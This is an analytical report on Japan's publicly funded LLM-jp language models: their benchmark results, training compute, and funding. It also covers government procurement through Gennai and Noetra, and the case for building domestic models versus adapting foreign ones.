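The gap is wider on hard reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, LLM-jp-4 scored 0.52 in English, against 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and 0.67 for gpt-oss-20b. It also trailed both on AIME, scoring 40% on the 2024 papers and 30% on the 2025 papers. third-intelligence found the same pattern.

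LLM-jp still improved greatly on its previous generation, whose best model had averaged only 0.307 on the same Japanese tests. The project had caught up with small foreign models in Japanese, but not in English, science or mathematics.

### LLM-jp-4.1

The centre released LLM-jp-4.1 on 28 September 2026. It consists of retuned versions of the first two LLM-jp-4 models and of a dense model with 33 billion parameters added to the series after April. According to NII's *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026), the main changes were better performance in science and mathematics, shorter answers and the ability to call external tools. The team tuned the models on about 35 billion tokens, roughly three times as many as before.

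On a broad test suite, the 33B model's average score beat those of Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3.1 32B. Olmo is one of the joint leaders for openness at Artificial Analysis, and the comparison with it is encouraging for LLM-jp, although the suite includes Japanese tasks and Olmo's makers designed it for English. The 33B model also roughly matched gpt-oss-120b, but this is less impressive than the model names suggest because gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, while the 33B model uses all of its parameters.

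Newer models of similar size remained ahead of LLM-jp-4, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, Google's Gemma-4-31B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The gap was widest in mathematics and science. Two days after the release, the team added a warning that a quirk of the test had marked much of the Qwen and Muse models' working code as wrong, so the true lead of those models is probably larger than in the published averages.

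The team also demoted MT-Bench to a secondary measure because scores were levelling off and its graders tended to reward long answers, while LLM-jp was trying to make its models more concise. After the update, the 33B model's Japanese MT-Bench score fell from 8.00 to 7.76, while its safety score rose from 3.79 to 4.08, just above GPT-4o's. It scored 3.83 on llm-jp-instructions, still below GPT-4o. The demotion was reasonable, but it came only five months after NII had based a headline on its MT-Bench results.

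In an internal experiment, LLM-jp considerably raised its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, by training on data that other developers had published. The team refused to train the released models on that data because those developers had relied on output from other companies' models, Akinai reported.

After a similar check on the training data for LLM-jp's image-reading model, the team removed or corrected data with doubtful terms before the full release on 1 September. The team acknowledged that the model trailed Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on many tasks. The April test version had matched an older Qwen model on average and beaten it on questions about Japanese culture.

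### How much of the gap is scale?

A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a model at

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to correct it. For the 8B model, that gives 6 × 8.6 billion parameters × 11.7 trillion tokens, or about 6.0 × 10²³ operations.

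| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 3.8 billion | 11.7 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion | 11.7 trillion | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

Meta thus used about 60 times as much computing on its largest 2024 model as NII used on LLM-jp-4 8B. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish the figures needed for this calculation, but their lead in computing is probably even larger. No change in data rules could close a gap of that size, so scale is likely the main reason LLM-jp-4 trails models such as GPT-5.4.

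Scale explains less of the gap between models of the same size. The Qwen3 model that scored 88% on AIME has about as many parameters as LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B, both in total and active per token. It may have been trained on more text, but training methods matter too. LLM-jp-4 was trained without reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for its successes. third-intelligence added some reinforcement learning and extra examples of reasoning, raising the AIME score from 38% to 43% and the GPQA score from 0.49 to 0.55. These gains closed only a small part of the gap.

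The openness rules seem to have done little harm in pre-training, where LLM-jp could rebuild the forbidden datasets with other models. They did more harm in tuning, especially in mathematics, as the AIME experiment showed. They also limited which models LLM-jp could learn from. The 33B model may have ended up level with gpt-oss-120b because a model that learns mostly from another's answers often struggles to surpass it.

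Another Japanese project, Swallow LLM (2026), instead trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b further and reported a leading average score among open models on Japanese tasks. This approach benefits from the computing OpenAI had already put into the model, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the base model's training data.

To address both scale and method, NII is preparing LLM-jp-4.2 with reinforcement learning, and in April it announced a mixture-of-experts model with 332 billion parameters for release by March 2027. Three weeks later, Kurohashi's slides listed the model at 305 billion parameters, 29 billion of them active. If NII trains it on as much text as it used for the smaller models, the training will take about 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than the 172B model took in 2024.

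## 2026: government purchasing, the one-trillion-yen programme and the value of public spending

In 2026 the Japanese government became a customer for domestic AI models and a much larger investor in them. The Digital Agency chose Japanese models to test in Gennai, its AI service for government staff, and METI awarded 387.3 billion yen to a new company, Noetra, to develop models for robots. Neither decision involved LLM-jp, which continued to run on far smaller grants from MEXT.

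### Gennai's call for domestic models

The call opened on 2 December 2025 and closed at the end of January. Companies and research institutes could enter any language model developed in Japan, including small or specialised ones. According to the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), the model could be trained from scratch or built on another one, but applicants had to say which. They had to show that it could run securely on the Government Cloud, compare it with leading foreign models, and explain how they kept pirated material out of the training data, which they did not have to publish. They also had to supply the model free of charge until March 2027, with technical support.

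The agency then tested each model online, using 50 prepared questions that applicants had not seen. One sample question asked for the main points of a "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty" of 2018, which does not exist, to see whether the model would invent some. Others covered administrative law, Japanese grammar and racial or national prejudice. Each applicant got a different random selection, which made cheating harder but means two models' results are not strictly comparable.

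The Digital Agency chose seven models in March. By the summer it was planning to test models from five companies, and its *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* does not explain the drop. Three of the models, NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime, were to run on SAKURA Cloud, the only Japanese service in the Government Cloud.

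Fujitsu developed Takane from a model by the Canadian company Cohere, so a "domestic" model in Gennai can have a foreign base. But the government sees some value in avoiding a foreign base. When the digital minister, Matsumoto, announced that civil servants would get Preferred Networks' translation model, he stressed that the company had designed and trained it entirely in Japan.

No LLM-jp model was chosen for Gennai, and NII probably did not enter one. In his July 2026 report to MEXT's information committee, Kurohashi listed projects in medicine, education and research funding, and talks with several ministries about using LLM-jp, but did not mention Gennai. The timing was poor because the call closed two months before LLM-jp-4 came out. A research centre might also have found it hard to justify using a research grant to give ministries free technical support.

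Gennai reached about 100,000 government employees in May 2026 and was due to expand to about 180,000, according to eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026). The agency scheduled blind tests for September to November, in which staff would choose between answers from different models without knowing which model wrote each one. The tests would compare the domestic models with those already in Gennai, which in July included Amazon Nova Lite and several versions of Anthropic's Claude. The agency planned to publish a summary of the results in winter 2026 and to start paying for the best domestic models in fiscal 2027, which begins in April.

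eWEEK pointed out that a preference test cannot show which model is most accurate or economical, and that the agency had not published its sample size, its mix of tasks or its method for counting errors. This is a serious weakness for a government tool, because a fluent answer that misstates the law could easily beat a clumsy one that gets it right.

### Noetra and the one-trillion-yen programme

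METI announced its aid for Noetra on 30 June 2026. SoftBank and other firms had founded the company to develop a multimodal model. The model is meant to handle images and other data as well as text, and to serve as the basis for AI that controls robots. The ministry wants to make it widely available to Japanese companies and to catch up with the United States and China, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026), a Jiji Press report. Engineers from SoftBank and Preferred Networks are to work on the model with support from AIST, a national research institute. They plan to release a first version by March 2027 and an improved one every year.

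*Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), by Shinya Kato of the market research firm IDC, puts the programme's total at one trillion yen, including the 387.3 billion for the first year. METI had said only that it planned further aid. Noetra has 44 corporate owners, with Sony Group, SoftBank, NEC and Honda at the core. Its computing platform will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system and should have at least 30 times the theoretical performance of ABCI 3.0, on which NII trained LLM-jp-4. Construction starts in April 2027 and the platform opens in June 2028, so Noetra will have to train its first models elsewhere.

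Noetra's dependence on NVIDIA may go beyond processors. In the week of the platform's announcement, Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki Heavy Industries and other manufacturers committed to building on NVIDIA's open models for robots. In Kato's view, Japan has given up control of the computing in the hope of keeping control of its industrial data and the resulting models. He thought that both the praise for an "all-Japan" achievement and the complaints about a single supplier overlooked this.

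Kato worried more about the owners. The model will need data from their factories and other workplaces, but each company regards its data as a trade secret and has competitors among the other owners. If they do share it, each may demand a model suited to its own products, and the result could be "optimal for no one". These are good reasons to doubt Noetra, but they do not apply to LLM-jp, which has no shareholders and relies mostly on data that anyone can obtain.

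### What LLM-jp costs

MEXT's grants to NII's project since 2023 total about 15.5 billion yen. One year of aid to Noetra is 25 times that amount and about 70 times NII's funding for fiscal 2026.

| Fiscal year | Regular budget (billion yen) | Supplementary budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 4.24 |
| 2024 | 0.69 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 0.82 | 4.7 |
| 2026 | 0.8 | – |

The figures come from MEXT's first review sheet, its budget papers of January 2025 and January 2026, and the Cabinet Office's spending lists for fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. They exclude computing that METI paid for through GENIAC in 2024, and separate grants for medical and educational models. MEXT has tried to make the funding steadier. According to a Cabinet Office table, it appears to have requested 2.79 billion yen for the regular 2026 budget, but it received less than a third of that.

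The supplementary money for fiscal 2025 was for computing, and a rough calculation suggests that sums of this size are reasonable for what NII has built. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, puts the cost of the final training run of Olmo 3.1 32B at about $2.75 million. If LLM-jp trained its 33B model on as much text as the two smaller LLM-jp-4 models, the three together took about 2.7 times as much computing as Olmo, which at the same price would cost $7.5 million, or 1.1 billion yen at 150 yen to the dollar. The guide also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that total computing, including experiments and other development work, is between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. The full cost would then be between 1.3 and 4.5 billion yen, at most about the size of one supplementary budget.

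In July 2026 the centre had 149 members, including 43 researchers and 16 technical staff. It published 52 papers in fiscal 2025, up from 27 the year before, and released 251 models, up from 54. The increase in models is weak evidence of progress, since NII had only a few main models in that period and the rest were presumably variants and experimental versions.

Official scrutiny of the spending has been limited. MEXT's 2023 advance evaluation covered cost-effectiveness in one sentence, which reasoned that the project would produce the expected outputs and so should be worth more than it cost. The ministry's review sheet from the same year had no outside expert review. The internal reviewers asked only for efficient spending and better cost-effectiveness, and the officials in charge promised to recheck unit prices. They set no numerical targets because these depended on talks with NII. MEXT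 scheduled its assessment of the project's effects for fiscal 2029, the year after the funding ends.

### Who uses the models

Downloads of LLM-jp's models and datasets had reached 4.74 million by 1 July 2026, according to Kurohashi. They averaged about 270,000 a month in fiscal 2025 but only about 170,000 a month from April to June 2026, the quarter when LLM-jp-4 was released. The slowdown is surprising because NII said the release had been well received. However, download counts are a poor measure of use, because automated systems can fetch the same model repeatedly and many people try a model only once.

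The community had grown to more than 2,800 members from over 700 organisations by July, but average attendance at its study meetings fell from 146 in fiscal 2024 to 96 in fiscal 2025. NII also counted 18 technical consultations in just over two years, a modest number for a project meant to raise the level of Japanese industry. These were with outside organisations including Rakuten, the electronics maker Murata, a Red Cross hospital and the National Police Agency.

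Derived models are stronger evidence. With Cabinet Office funding, researchers built a medical model, SIP-jmed-llm, from LLM-jp and a medical corpus of about 80 billion tokens. Kurohashi reported that it was the first sovereign model trained from scratch to reach the pass mark of Japan's medical licensing examination. NII is also developing models to support schoolteachers and pupils, and studying whether AI could help match grant applications with reviewers. Companies such as GMO Connect and third-intelligence have also worked with LLM-jp-4, but the largest projects in Kurohashi's report are all publicly funded. These projects show that researchers and public bodies find the models useful, but not whether many businesses would choose them.

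LLM-jp's best claim to a practical advantage is its models' knowledge of Japan. On a multiple-choice test of Japanese culture, including manners at hot springs, LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B scored 55%, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 34% and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B 21%. But LLM-jp wrote the test, and its own previous model scored 0.5%. The published example has four options, so guessing should earn about 25%. Some models therefore probably lost marks for the form of their answers, and the gap in knowledge may be smaller than the gap in scores.

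### Would adapting a foreign model be better value?

Critics of domestic models can point to stronger foreign models that are free to download. In Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models*, Tasuku Kashiwamura of the Daiichi Life Research Institute, discussing cyber defence, noted that most of the best models came from the United States and China. He recommended that Japan prepare for risks by using widely available open models, among other measures. He did not single out LLM-jp, but his advice applies to it as a product because open-weight models of similar size beat it in mathematics and science.

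The Swallow project, run mostly by researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST, trains such models further. By February 2026 it had released 135 models, and its models had been downloaded 2.3 million times and its datasets 540,000 times. A month later, LLM-jp's combined total for models and datasets was higher, at 4.2 million downloads.

Swallow does not publish its costs, so a direct comparison per yen is not possible. Figures from Lu and colleagues suggest how much computing can be saved by adapting an existing model. Singapore's SEA-LION team used about 76,000 processor-hours to adapt a 70B Llama model to South-East Asian languages. Switzerland's Apertus, a model of the same size trained from scratch, required about 6 million, nearly 80 times as many. The SEA-LION team had also started from scratch in 2023, partly because the original LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use.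 It switched to adaptation once models with better licences appeared and full pre-training became impractical for a government team. Looking back, the team advised governments with limited money or expertise to adapt existing open models.

This is the most damaging argument against LLM-jp if its purpose is to give Japan a good Japanese chatbot. Lu and colleagues also note that buying works well when global companies already support a country's main language, as they do Japanese. That is less true of Khmer and Lao, which SEA-LION had to serve. The argument is weaker against LLM-jp as a research project, because adapted models inherit their base models' undisclosed training data.

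Another criticism is that Japan spreads its money too thinly. In a September 2025 talk that included personal views, Shoji Watanabe blamed Japan's lag in AI development partly on low investment, a shortage of skilled people and a failure of "selection and concentration". He thought Japan would struggle to compete on scale but still needed AI trained on local language, culture and history. The criticism applies more to GENIAC, which has dozens of projects, than to LLM-jp, although LLM-jp overlaps with NICT's models. Noetra is an attempt to concentrate resources, but its problems with 44 owners suggest that owners who pool their money may still not share an aim.

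Some politicians now put more weight on using AI than on making it. In its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), the Liberal Democratic Party's AI panel declared that the main contest had shifted to using AI throughout society. That view would favour spending on services such as Gennai, whichever country's models they use.

### The case for building

Kurohashi's first argument for LLM-jp is that it trains people. More than half of the students who took part went on to research and development jobs in industry, and the centre lists NTT, Sony, SoftBank and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries among the companies its students have joined. Many of them might have found such jobs anyway, but few other places in Japan could have let them work on a large training run. Lu and colleagues call the disadvantage of putting off such experience "capability debt". Teams learn to build models through practice and failure, so a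 country that waits may find it harder to catch up even as computing gets cheaper. LLM-jp's wrong setting in 2024 was an expensive lesson of this kind. SoftBank and Preferred Networks also train people, so this case for public money depends on NII sharing what it learns more widely than companies do.

Open research is the benefit of LLM-jp that Swallow and Noetra would find hardest to replace. A study by Inaba and colleagues, which Kurohashi presented in his report, examined five sizes of LLM-jp-3 at 16 points during training. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal signals into simpler features, and found that the models first learned English and Japanese separately and later linked them. The study was possible because LLM-jp had kept the intermediate versions of the models.

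However, the largest model in that study had only 3.7 billion parameters. Research of this kind justifies a series of small, fully open models more clearly than the 300-billion-parameter model that NII is now training. NII can argue that large models may behave differently, and that nobody will know until someone builds one in the open. This is plausible, but NII will have to show it with research that could not have been done on a smaller model.

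Officials and companies also want protection against losing access to foreign AI models. In a survey by MM Research Institute, 67% of corporate cyber-defence staff feared that data could leak abroad or that foreign governments could suddenly restrict their AI models. Running a downloaded open-weight model in Japan removes most of both risks at little cost, which is why Kashiwamura recommended open models. If foreign companies stopped releasing strong open models, LLM-jp would leave Japan with the people, data and methods to make new ones, though the country would still need imported processors.

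Bargaining power is a weaker reason to fund LLM-jp. Lu and colleagues argue that domestic capability can improve a country's bargaining position with foreign suppliers even if it never leads the world. This works only if suppliers believe the country could switch to another model. LLM-jp may be a credible alternative for simple work such as extracting data from documents, but free Qwen or gpt-oss models give the government the same leverage. Gennai probably gives it more, since the platform will have up to 180,000 users and can offer them models from several suppliers.

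*Buy versus Build* does not give a formula for weighing these benefits against the cost, and it is not a neutral source, since some of its authors led work on SEA-LION and Apertus. Still, its advice helps to distinguish LLM-jp from Noetra. It recommends modest early investments, such as small training projects and national test suites, that keep the option of building open without committing a country to full-scale training. LLM-jp's first models and published data fit that description well, and its budget is still small by the standards of the field. Noetra is a large commitment to one industrial plan, so METI needs much stronger evidence that companies will use the results.

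Lu and colleagues also advise governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as a widening gap in capability or a marked improvement in open models. MEXT's review sheet contains no such conditions for LLM-jp. The grant runs until March 2029, and Kurohashi told the committee that NII was looking for ways to fund the centre after that.
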